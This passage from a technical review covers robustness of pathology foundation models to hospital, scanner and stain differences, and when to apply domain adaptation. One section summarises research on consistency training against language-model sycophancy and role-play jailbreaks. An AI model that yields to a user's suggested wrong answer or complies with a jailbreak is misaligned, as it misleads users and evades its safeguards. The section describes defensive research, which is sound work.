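Kömen, de Jong and colleagues built a public benchmark, PathoROB, around this index. It covers about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work. All 20 foundation models they tested had robustness deficits, and the hospital a patch came from could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue in the training data. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) report in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* that scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

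The index ignores any patch whose neighbors all share its class and hospital, which is a weakness that matters for a safety-relevant system. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10% to 46% of the lymph node patches counted, depending on the model. They propose a margin that exists for every patch and compares the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals with the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin, but the patches of another class from the same hospital were closer for 12.9% of patches with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. Every model they tested had some such patches.

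### Whether scale solves the problem

Ebbert and Della Corte report that Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the size of a model's training set and its robustness, which would favor waiting for models trained on more data. But De Jong and colleagues found Phikon-v2 less robust than the older Phikon, which had much less training data.

In their own test on prostate biopsies, Ebbert and Della Corte trained a nearest-neighbor classifier on eight slides and tested it on a ninth. Virchow2, pretrained on 3.1 million slides, was right 47.2% of the time. Its predecessor Virchow, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on half as many slides, was right 50.8% of the time. HistoEncoder, a small model pretrained only on prostate tissue, did best, at 59.7%. Nine slides are too few to rank models confidently, but the result fits the evidence from CLIP that matching the pretraining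 data to the target can matter more than size.

HistoEncoder's features also identified the slide a patch came from more accurately than any other model's (90.3%). So a backbone can encode a lot of information about the nuisance and still generalize better than the others. The danger depends on whether the classifier uses that information, as the X-ray models of Compton and colleagues seem to have done.

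In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested this for pathology backbones. They trained slide classifiers on data from two hospitals, gradually strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis from none to very strong, and tested them on slides with no such link. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, by a large amount for most combinations, but the two backbones pretrained on both images and text, CONCH and KEEP, held up notably well on one of the breast cancer datasets.

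### Correcting the features afterward

The easiest fix is to correct the backbone's output without changing the backbone. *Batch correction*, which comes from genetics, estimates how each hospital shifts and scales each feature, then reverses those changes. Ebbert and Della Corte report that even stain normalization and batch correction together didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy across centers in the study by Kömen and colleagues. BIFOLD gives a somewhat more positive summary, in which several such techniques substantially reduce the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals but don't eliminate it.

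Carretero and colleagues had worse results with ComBat, a standard batch correction method. They tested 48 combinations of backbone, classifier and dataset, and averaged each one's performance over all strengths of the link between hospital and diagnosis. ComBat lowered the score in 34 combinations, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. It helped in 9 of 12 combinations on lymph nodes and hurt in 11 of 12 on one of the breast cancer datasets. A likely reason for the harm is that batch correction adjusts each hospital's data as a whole. If hospital A supplied most of the tumors, part of the difference between the hospitals' features is the difference between tumor and healthy tissue, and the correction can remove some of that too.

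Domain-adversarial training can also be applied on top of a frozen backbone. Zhang, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, trains a small network there against a classifier that predicts the hospital, as in DANN. This made the hospital much harder to predict and kept or improved accuracy on the disease. Nguyen and Ho (2026), in *fmMAP*, report similar success with another correction on eight foundation models. Both papers test their own methods. The warning about unequal class frequencies applies to any method that keeps a classifier from predicting the hospital.

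### SPECTRA: training on registered slides

Real pairs avoid the confusion between hospital and disease, and the public dataset PLISM contains many. It consists of scans of thin neighboring sections from a block with 46 types of human tissue. The sections were stained in 13 ways and each was scanned on seven scanners, giving 91 digital slides. Software aligned the slides so that the same position shows the same tissue in each.

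*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses these slides to retrain existing foundation models, with a method called SPECTRA:

1. Set aside two scanners and three stains for testing. The other five scanners and ten stains make 50 training conditions.
2. Pick two of these conditions and 900 positions on the slide, which gives 1,800 patches.
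3. For each patch in the first condition, compute the similarity of its features to those of all 900 patches in the second condition. Do the same in the other direction.
4. Adjust the model so that the patch from the same position is the most similar, and repeat with new conditions and positions.

If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between patch $i$ in one condition and patch $j$ in the other, the basic loss for patch $i$ is

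$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/0.07}}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}e^{s_{ij}/0.07}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct match. If the correct match has a similarity of 0.8 and the other 899 patches each have 0.2, that probability is 85%. If the correct match has a similarity of only 0.5 and the others stay at 0.2, the probability is 7%.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and come from the same scanner, so the model can't use either to find the match and has to rely on the tissue. The method needs no diagnoses.

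SPECTRA freezes the original weights and trains small *adapters*. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries. The adapters have less than 5% as many parameters as the backbone. After training, the team can add $BA$ to $W$, so the final model runs as fast as the original. The best versions came after only 100 to 200 training steps.

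RI rose for all seven models. The last column has the results of a similar study by Filiot and colleagues, who started from almost the same values:

| Model | Before | After SPECTRA | Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | not tested |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.917 |
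| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | not tested |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.918 |

These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The held-out scanners and stains are a cleaner test. Given a patch and 256 candidates from another scanner, the original models found the match 75% to 98% of the time and the retrained ones more than 99%. Across stains, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. However, the positions on the slide were the same as in training, so this tests new stains and scanners but not new tissue.

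Performance on other tasks mostly improved too. On 38 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations, average AUC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. But even when RI changed a lot, the accuracy of predicting tissue class from nearest neighbors hardly changed. For Phikon-v2 on the lymph node patches, RI rose from 0.023 to 0.775 and balanced accuracy from 95.5% to 96.5%. A patch in that test can have neighbors from its own hospital, so the result doesn't show how accurate the predictions would be at a new hospital. None of the experiments measured diagnostic accuracy in a clinic.

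However, average calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy, grew for four of the seven models. In the worst case, UNI2-h on a small breast cancer dataset, it rose from 8.4% to 23.4% while the F1 score improved. A hospital that uses confidence scores to decide which patches a pathologist must check would have to recalibrate them. On one 32-class dataset, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The experiments don't show whether the models lost a shortcut there or useful information about the tissue.

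An older attempt with matched scans is a further reason for caution. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), pretraining on images of the same tissue from several scanners made the features more alike, but it didn't close the gap between scanners when the model outlined tumors. The suspected cause was connections in the network that bypass the aligned features. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, had more success with a contrastive loss on matched scans, but applied it while training for one specific task. SPECTRA changes the backbone itself, so other teams can reuse the result for their own tasks.

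### A company's results without a recipe

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), at the company Waiv, had reported comparable gains a few months earlier in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. They retrained ten foundation models. Average RI rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, with an improvement for every model. None of the five hospitals in the lymph node data had contributed to the retraining.

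The SPECTRA paper describes its tests in detail but notes that it doesn't disclose the loss, the training data or how the pairs were made. Waiv has released two of the ten retrained models. A hospital can test these on its own slides, but it can't check whether the training covered its scanner or apply the method to another backbone.

Filiot and colleagues observed no trade-off between robustness and performance. Their overall rankings support this, but in their tables calibration error rose for five of the ten models and fell for the other five. UNI2-h became better calibrated, but with SPECTRA it became worse, so greater robustness probably doesn't have to worsen calibration. The method also didn't make the weakest backbone, Phikon, robust. On the lymph node data, its robustness index rose only from 0.011 to 0.244, so the hospital still dominated.

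### The same answer with and without a cue

Language models can also be swayed by nuisance cues in a prompt. A user who mentions a wrong answer can sway the model toward it, a failure known as *sycophancy*. A request that the model would normally refuse may succeed inside a role-playing story, which is one kind of *jailbreak*. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat both as failures of invariance and compare two ways of training on pairs of prompts, each pair containing a clean prompt and the same prompt with the cue added.

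The first, which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, works on the output. The model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give that same answer to the prompt with the cue. The second works on the model's internal activations. If $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at position $t$ in layer $l$, the loss is the average over positions and layers of

$$\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{with cue})-h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean})\rVert^2$$

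where $h^0$ comes from the model as it was before training. This is the pair penalty from the start of the section, with a fixed target that prevents the activations from collapsing to a point. It covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

Before training, the researchers checked whether the second idea could work. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on the prompt with the cue and copied in its activations from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying activations at only one layer raised the rate to just 65%.

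Both kinds of training reduced sycophancy about equally, in four Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and didn't lower scores on a general knowledge test. Training on outputs worked better against jailbreaks, but it requires the developer to generate new answers for every new model. It also did better than fine-tuning on existing answers from an older, weaker model, which made the models less capable.

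A more serious problem is that the model trains on its own answers. If it gives a wrong or harmful answer to the clean prompt, training spreads that answer to the other versions. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing forms of misalignment worse. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes another limit, which is that the model learns to follow cues less but does not learn which cues are worth following. One example of a cue from Irpan and colleagues is the remark that a math expert usually picks answer B. In their example B is wrong, but an expert's opinion is often good evidence, just as a savanna is good evidence for an elephant, so a model that ignores all such remarks loses useful information.

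### Finding pairs that isolate the nuisance

A pair teaches the model to ignore everything that differs between its two members, so the choice of pairs decides what the model unlearns:

| Nuisance | Possible pair | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | One slide scanned on two machines | Small errors in alignment |
| Stain | Neighboring sections with different stains | The sections contain partly different cells |
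| Stain | One image and a recolored copy | The copy changes only the color |
| A cue in a prompt | One question with and without the cue | The cue may be relevant |
| Patients and procedures | None | |

Rescanned slides are safer than neighboring sections for training the tumor detector to find small metastases. A tiny cluster of tumor cells may be present in one section and missing from the next, and a model trained to treat the two alike learns to overlook it. The SPECTRA paper acknowledges more generally that such pairs may suppress real biological differences.

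Pairs are also useful before any training, because they show how much of the gap the nuisance explains. Suppose the new hospital rescans 200 source patches from 200 patients on its own machine. The detector gets 186 of the original images right and 176 of the new ones. The scanner then accounts for 5 points of the 11-point gap. If 14 patches went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the standard error of that difference is

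$$\frac{\sqrt{14+4-10^2/200}}{200}\approx 0.021$$

so the 95% interval is about 5 ± 4 points. Two separate samples of 200 would give about ±6, because they would also differ in how hard their patches are. If the scanner explains most of the gap, training on matched scans is worth the effort. If it explains a point or two, the team should look elsewhere.

The team can start with the cheaper options. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumors, found that foundation models were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter with strong augmentation and no matched slides. The adapter's features showed fewer traces of their source dataset. SPECTRA's code is public,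 so a team with its own rescanned slides can use them in place of PLISM or alongside it.

No one can make a matched pair for the last row of the table. The same patient can't be a typical case at both hospital A and hospital B, and rescanning can't reproduce the effects of a different surgical procedure. The part of the gap that remains after rescanning and restaining comes from differences like these or from causes nobody has identified, and invariance to color won't reduce it.

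## Deciding whether to adapt to unlabeled target data

A hospital that can't label or rescan slides probably still has thousands of unlabeled ones in its archive, and unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) can use them to train a detector for that hospital. Feature alignment did badly with unlabeled data on realistic shifts, but Noisy Student, a form of self-training, beat ordinary training on the WILDS tumor task. Most current UDA methods for images rely on self-training. The team has to decide whether adaptation improves enough on source-only fine-tuning of a strong backbone, and it may have few or no target labels for the comparison.

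### Self-training with a slow teacher

The simplest kind of self-training uses the source-only model's predictions on target images as labels for training a new model. If the first model mistakes dark-stained healthy tissue for tumor, the new model learns to make the same mistake.

Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, describe how newer methods limit such errors. Their models do *semantic segmentation*, which means labeling every pixel of an image, in this case as road, car, person and so on. Training uses two copies of the network. The *student* learns by gradient descent, and the *teacher* supplies labels for the target images. One training step goes as follows:

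1. Compute the student's ordinary loss on a batch of labeled source images.
2. Label a batch of target images with the teacher, and record how confident it is.
3. Compute the student's loss on the teacher's labels, both for the target images and for copies with large parts hidden.
4. Update the student, then move the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's.

If $\theta$ are the student's weights and $\theta'$ the teacher's, the last step is

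$$\theta'_{t+1}=\alpha\,\theta'_t+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

With $\alpha=0.999$, for example, each step moves the teacher's weights a thousandth of the way toward the student's, so a few bad batches hardly change the labels. A mistake that persists for thousands of steps will still affect the teacher.

The confidence weight $q$ is the share of pixels in an image for which the teacher's highest class probability exceeds a threshold. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) sets the threshold at 0.968. If 60% of the pixels in a foggy street scene pass, the losses on that image are multiplied by 0.6. This reduces the influence of confusing images, especially early in training, but not of confident errors. If the teacher assigns 99% probability to tumor for dark healthy tissue, the wrong label still gets full weight.

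Hiding parts of the image makes the student use context. VFM-UDA++ hides 70% of the image, and the student has to predict the labels that the teacher gave with the whole image in view. The complete loss is

$$L_S+q\,(\lambda_T L_T+\lambda_M L_M)+\lambda_F L_F$$

where $L_S$ is the source loss, $L_T$ the loss on the teacher's labels and $L_M$ the same loss with parts of the image hidden. The last term, $L_F$, penalizes features that drift away from those of the pretrained backbone, and the $\lambda$s are fixed weights. No term requires source and target features to have the same distribution, so the argument that feature alignment guarantees errors when class frequencies differ doesn't apply directly. Wrong labels from the teacher can still do harm.

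### What adaptation adds to a strong backbone

Englert and colleagues used VFM-UDA++ to test whether unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is still worthwhile now that backbones are much better. Their target was Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and their backbone was DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on a large, varied collection of unlabeled images. They measured performance by *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to the class is divided by the number that at least one of them did, and mIoU is the average of these ratios over classes. A model trained on all the Cityscapes labels scores 85.0%, which serves as the ceiling.

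The source data came from synthetic datasets, such as images from the video game GTA5, or from real driving datasets:

| Labeled source data | Source-only fine-tuning | With UDA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 (synthetic) | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and SynScapes (synthetic) | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn (synthetic) | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| BDD (real) | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
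| BDD, Vistas and ACDC (real) | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

UDA helped a great deal with one synthetic source but not with three varied real ones. The 0.3-point loss there is too small to count as harm, but the team would have done extra work for no gain. Part of this drop in benefit is unavoidable, since a model at 83% has little room to improve. But UDA also closed a smaller share of the gap to the ceiling when the source data were better, 34% with the better set of three synthetic sources compared with 61% with GTA5 alone.

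The GTA5 result doesn't depend on one laboratory's method. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) improved from 71.9% to 78.2% on the same transfer with a different adaptation method. The details of self-training do matter, though. In experiments by Englert and colleagues, the simplest version, which has no slow teacher, reached only 73.6% and achieved less than a quarter of the full method's gain.

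In the sets of three synthetic sources, replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the score by 3.8 points for source-only fine-tuning but only 0.7 for UDA. Across the whole table, source-only scores range from 71.8% to 83.0%, while UDA scores range from 79.8% to 82.7%. UDA therefore partly protects against a poor choice of source data, which is valuable to a developer who has no target labels and can't tell whether the training set is more like the good mixture or the bad one.

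Adding more unlabeled target images barely helped, except with the poorer synthetic mixture. Extra Cityscapes images changed the score by −0.3 points with GTA5 and not at all with the three better synthetic sources. Adding street scenes from four other datasets changed it by +0.5 and −0.2 points, respectively. With the poorer mixture, the added variety raised the score from 80.8% to 82.2%, for a total gain of 6.3 points over source-only fine-tuning. In another set of experiments by Englert and Dubbelman, with GTA5 as the source, broadening the target images from Cityscapes to five real datasets lowered the Cityscapes score from 77.1% to 73.4%, but raised the score on WildDash2, a more varied dataset not used in training. A team adapting to one hospital should therefore begin with slides from that hospital, and it doesn't need the entire archive.

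A model that specializes in one target might get worse elsewhere, so Englert and colleagues also tested on WildDash2. UDA raised the score there by 0.8 to 3.5 points in every row of the table.

### What 186 labels add

Englert and colleagues then gave both approaches labels for 186 Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the labeled training set:

| Source data | Source-only | UDA | 186 labels | UDA and 186 labels | All target labels |
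|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic datasets, with UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Three real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

With synthetic sources, 186 labels added 3.3 points, while unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) on all the unlabeled images added 1.8. Using both did as well as full supervision. With real sources, neither the labels nor UDA helped much alone, but together they added 1.7 points.

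One possible reason is that datasets follow different labeling rules. Englert and Dubbelman show that annotators sometimes outlined each bar of a fence and sometimes the whole fence. They also trained a model on real datasets other than Cityscapes. It stayed 2 points below the ceiling, which they attribute partly to such differences. Finding out which rule the target follows requires at least a few labeled target images, and self-training could then apply the rule to the unlabeled ones. If the new hospital has its own rule for isolated tumor cells, a small labeled set could help the detector in the same way.

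Fine-tuning on 186 labeled images from one narrow target also lowered the real-source model's WildDash2 score from 73.9% to 71.7%. With UDA, the score was 73.8%, so adapting seems to have prevented most of this forgetting.

Englert and colleagues conclude that UDA isn't a key technology for autonomous driving, because source-only fine-tuning performs almost as well and is simpler. They would keep UDA as a fallback for when the domain gap is large and there are no target labels. Their evidence comes from one target and one main method, on street scenes that DINOv2 probably learned well in pretraining. A hospital with an unusual stain may be closer to the GTA5 case.

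### When the backbone already knows the target

A small study of text suggests that the backbone's knowledge of the target matters as much as the source data do. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, classified texts as positive or negative. They froze each backbone and trained a small network on its features, using labeled restaurant and product reviews as the source and either film reviews or financial news as the target. FinBERT is a backbone with additional pretraining on financial text, while Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B is a small general-purpose model. The contrastive loss pulls source texts with the same label together and pushes others apart. These are the macro F1 scores on financial news:

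| Added objective | Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive loss on source labels | 0.549 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.763 |

Alignment with DANN and MMD more than doubled the general model's score, but DANN made FinBERT clearly worse. Tran and colleagues suspect that DANN suppresses the features that distinguish financial text from reviews, which are what make FinBERT useful. MMD also aligns features but didn't hurt FinBERT, so this explanation may apply only to adversarial training. On film reviews, which resemble the source, no objective improved any backbone by more than 0.003.

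These figures are weak evidence. The financial test set has only 93 texts, so the drop from 0.902 to 0.796 is a difference of roughly ten texts. Tran and colleagues ran each experiment once, except those with the largest model, where the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.118. The same 93 texts also served as the unlabeled target data, so the scores don't show how the models would do on later news. Without adaptation, the general model scored only 0.309, less than the roughly 0.38 it would have scored by labeling every text positive.

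The largest model's results show how unstable this setup is. It scored 0.421 without adaptation, at most 0.428 when adapted directly to financial news, and 0.944 when adapted to film reviews first. The order of training mattered far more than any of the objectives in the table.

### Adapting between two kinds of scan

Adaptation has a clearer success in medical imaging, on a shift that changes how the images look but not the anatomy. Doctors usually monitor vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumor on the nerve for balance, with MRI scans that require an injected contrast agent. Scans without the agent are safer and cheaper, but they look so different that a model trained on contrast scans can't be expected to work on them.

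*CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (Dorent, Kujawa and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition to bridge this gap. Teams received 105 contrast scans on which experts had outlined the tumor and the cochleas (the hearing organs), and 105 scans without contrast or outlines, from other patients. Their programs then had to outline both structures on 137 new scans without contrast. The best median Dice scores were 88.4% for the tumor and 85.7% for the cochleas, compared with 92.5% and 87.7% for full supervision.

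All the top teams used *image translation*, training a network to turn contrast scans into images that look like scans without contrast. The tumor stays in the same place, so the experts' outlines still apply, and the teams could train an ordinary segmentation network on the translated images.

Conditions were favorable for adaptation. All the scans came from one scanner at one institution. Every patient in both sets had a tumor, so a translation network could match the two sets without adding or removing tumors. With lymph nodes, most target slides may contain no tumor, so the network might learn to erase some tumors. The teams could also submit predictions for 32 more target scans to a leaderboard during development, which gave them some of the feedback that target labels would provide.

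When the anatomy changes, adaptation has to do more than translate the image style. Kalabizadeh, Griffanti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Content Alignment for Hippocampus Segmentation*, trained on scans of young, healthy people and tested on patients with dementia, in whom the hippocampus has shrunk. They standardized the brightness of the scans, then trained a network to deform the source brains and their outlines to resemble the target brains. This gave a relative improvement in Dice score of up to 15% over standard augmentation. The datasets were small, with 25 people in the source and 29 in the clinical target, but the result suggests that adaptation can handle more than style if the method models the difference between the populations.

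### When class frequencies change as well

In the street-scene and MRI experiments, the source and target had much the same mix of classes. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, tested what happens when the mix differs. They took 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets, including the tumor patches, and resampled the target to change its class frequencies by varying amounts. They then tested 13 adaptation methods on the resulting 560 pairs, training more than 30,000 models.

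The methods often beat source-only training when class frequencies changed little or not at all. When class frequencies changed severely, most did worse than source-only training, including self-training and test-time methods as well as DANN. On images, only Noisy Student stayed above this baseline.

Two corrections repaired most of the damage:

1. Before each pass through the data, sample the source so that all classes are equally common, and sample the target so that all *predicted* classes are equally common. Then adapt as usual.
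2. After training, estimate the true class frequencies in the target and use Bayes' rule to rescale the model's scores to match.

The corrections often added 2 to 10 points when class frequencies changed a lot, and made less than half a point of difference when they didn't change. The frequency estimates were useful even though they rely on methods like black-box shift estimation, which assume that images within each class stay the same, and that assumption was false in these tests. No single method was best everywhere. For text, the best overall choice was to rescale the scores of a source-only model without adapting it.

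Balancing by predicted class works poorly when one class is very rare. Suppose 2% of the new hospital's patches contain tumor, and the detector flags 90% of those and 10% of healthy patches. Only about 16% of the flagged patches then contain tumor. A sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patches would be about 8% tumor, far from the 50% in the source data. For routine lymph node slides, adding slides with known metastases to the unlabeled set would work better.

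### Choosing settings without target labels

All these methods have settings, such as the weights in the loss and the time to stop training. VFM-UDA++ took its confidence threshold from earlier work that used the same Cityscapes benchmark. A team with a new target has no such history to draw on, and many published results came from researchers who chose their settings by looking at target labels. Without labels, the team has to use a substitute score, called a *validator*:

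| Validator | What it measures | How a bad model can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Share of held-out source images classified correctly | The model fails only on the target |
| Importance weighting | Source accuracy, with more weight on images that resemble the target | Few source images resemble the target |
| Prediction entropy | Confidence on target images | The model is confidently wrong |
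| Circular validation | Accuracy on the source after adapting to the target and back, using predicted target labels | Two opposite errors cancel out |
| ClassAMI | Agreement between predicted classes and clusters of features | The clusters reflect the scanner, not the tissue |

Circular validation can give a perfect score to a model that gets every target case wrong. This would happen in the example by Zhao and colleagues, where alignment matches positive source inputs with negative target inputs, because adapting back to the source reverses the swap.

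*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) measured how well several validators track real target accuracy. It tested 20 classical adaptation methods, which work on fixed features, on 51 shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals. The correlation with test accuracy was 0.98 for a score based on target labels, 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance weighting, and 0.06 or lower for prediction entropy and two other validators. Even models with almost perfect scores on circular validation or importance weighting had accuracies from 50% to 100%. Some methods lost up to 10% of their accuracy when their settings were chosen without labels.

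Simple linear methods held up best, including a version of CORAL that transforms fixed features. On newsgroup posts, this CORAL raised accuracy from 59% to 73%. A more flexible method, which moves source examples onto target examples class by class, reached 97% there, but it lowered accuracy slightly on product reviews, and from 85% to 58% in a simulation where only class frequencies changed. A team that doesn't know which kind of shift it faces therefore has reason to prefer the less flexible method.

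Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) ran the largest test on deep networks in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They trained ten UDA methods with 100 random settings each, saved each model 20 times during training, and scored a million saved models. For each method, they used the validator that tracked target accuracy best. The models it chose were still 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate on average than those chosen with target labels. For DANN, the gap was 5.4 points. Gaps of this size could cancel the 1.8-point gain that Englert and colleagues measured with good synthetic sources.

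Each run started from a source-only model, so a perfect validator would never select a model worse than that one. On the three image collections that Musgrave and colleagues report together, selection with target labels never gave accuracy below the source-only model's, but selection with validators did in 66 of the 190 results. The largest loss was on a transfer from plain to colored digits, where the source-only model scored 57.6% and one method scored 63.2% when selected with target labels but 22.0% when selected without them.

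Source accuracy was the best validator for six of the ten methods, but it failed on a fourth collection, where it repeatedly selected the model from before adaptation because adapting lowered accuracy on the source. On one transfer in that collection, DANN could have raised target accuracy from 36.4% to 44.6%, but selecting by source accuracy yielded none of that gain.

Some combinations were much safer. MCC, a method that discourages the model from dividing its predictions between similar classes, fell below source-only accuracy on just one of 19 transfers when ClassAMI was used to select the model. MCC also ranked first among the deep methods that Lalou and colleagues tested. Someone who has to adapt without any target labels could reasonably start with this combination, though the test data were mostly photos, drawings and product pictures.

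A small labeled target set is a safer way to decide whether to adapt. Suppose the adapted detector's true accuracy is 5 points lower than the source-only detector's, and exactly one of the two is right on 12% of patches. On 200 independent labeled patches, the source-only detector should get about ten more right, with a standard deviation of just under five. The chance that the adapted detector scores higher is about 2%, or about 7% with 100 patches. The labels also measure target accuracy directly, without assumptions about how features or confidence relate to it.

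The team can still use validators to choose three or four adapted models, then compare those with the source-only model on the 200 labeled patches. If the team compared hundreds of candidates on those patches, some bad ones would look good by luck.

### Detectors that keep adapting after release

The adaptation described so far happens once, before release. Test-time adaptation continues while the detector is in use, so no one can check each version before it takes effect.

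Two common methods adjust *batch normalization*, the layers in many networks that subtract each feature's average and divide by its standard deviation. BN-adapt replaces the averages and deviations from the source with those of the incoming images. Tent also adjusts a scale and an offset for each feature to reduce the entropy of the predictions,

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. Entropy is zero whenever the model is certain, whether or not it is right. A detector that calls every patch healthy with complete certainty therefore reaches the minimum. This failure is known as *collapse*. Tent makes it less likely by changing only a few parameters, but nothing in its objective rules it out.

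BN-adapt can fail on a single slide even if the stain hasn't changed. Suppose a feature averages +1 on tumor patches and −1 on healthy ones, and the detector flags a patch when the normalized feature is above 0. In balanced training data the overall average is 0, so normalization leaves the cutoff halfway between the classes. If a new slide contains only healthy tissue, its average is −1. Subtracting that average moves the healthy patches to an average of 0, so the detector flags about half of them.

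Garg and colleagues found that both methods performed much worse when class frequencies changed. With balancing and rescaling, both were among the best methods under the most extreme changes. But Garg and colleagues could estimate class frequencies from a whole target dataset, whereas an installed detector may have only the last few slides.

A scanner fault, a week of unusual cases, or deliberately manipulated images can change a detector that learns from incoming data, and the change may last after the cause has gone. Hospitals should therefore apply the same checks to adaptation data as to training data. They should also keep earlier versions of the detector so that they can return to one that worked.

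Regulators have to know which version they are authorizing. In the US, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a medical device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission for each one. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA also recommends that the plan specify whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether every device gets the same update or each site gets its own.

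The guidance therefore allows for a detector that adapts to each hospital, even automatically. Writing the protocol is harder, because it has to set the performance tests and acceptance criteria in advance. Checking a criterion such as "sensitivity of at least 90%" requires labeled tumor cases from the hospital, and a validator can't replace them. Adapting once per hospital and freezing the result fits such a protocol much more easily than continual updating, because it produces one finished version to test.

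### Conditions for and against adapting

| Situation | Decision | Result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The source data are synthetic or narrow, and the team can't broaden them | Adapt | A gain of 8.0 points with GTA5 alone (Englert and colleagues) |
| Only the imaging method differs, and the same structures appear in both sets | Adapt, for example by image translation | Tumor outlines within 4.1 points of full supervision (Dorent and colleagues) |
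| The team has a few hundred target labels and many unlabeled images | Train on the labels and adapt | The same score as with all target labels (Englert and colleagues) |
| The source data are real and varied, and the backbone is strong | Don't adapt | A change of −0.3 points (Englert and colleagues) |
| The backbone has had pretraining on the target's kind of data | Avoid DANN | FinBERT's drop from 0.902 to 0.796, on 93 texts (Tran and colleagues) |
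| Class frequencies differ a lot, and the team can't correct for it | Don't adapt | Most methods below source-only training (Garg and colleagues) |
| No target labels are available to compare the models | Keep the source-only model, unless the source data are clearly poor | 66 of 190 results below source-only accuracy (Musgrave and colleagues) |

Several of these rows apply to the tumor detector. Having only three source hospitals is a reason to adapt, but tumors will be much rarer in routine slides than in the training patches. The developer can label the audit sample first, then run self-training once on slides from the new hospital, with known metastases added to the unlabeled set. If the adapted detector doesn't clearly beat the source-only one on the audit sample, including on the patches with tumor, the hospital should get the source-only detector, which is simpler to validate and maintain.

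## Setting the rule for when the system abstains

Any detector the hospital installs will get some cases wrong. In *selective prediction*, the detector abstains on the cases where its confidence is lowest and passes them to a pathologist. The team has to choose the confidence threshold below which the detector abstains, and a threshold that works at the source hospitals may fail at the new one.

### Coverage, selective risk and the reviewers' own errors

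A selective detector $f$ has a confidence score $g(x)$, often the probability of its top class, and answers only if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases:

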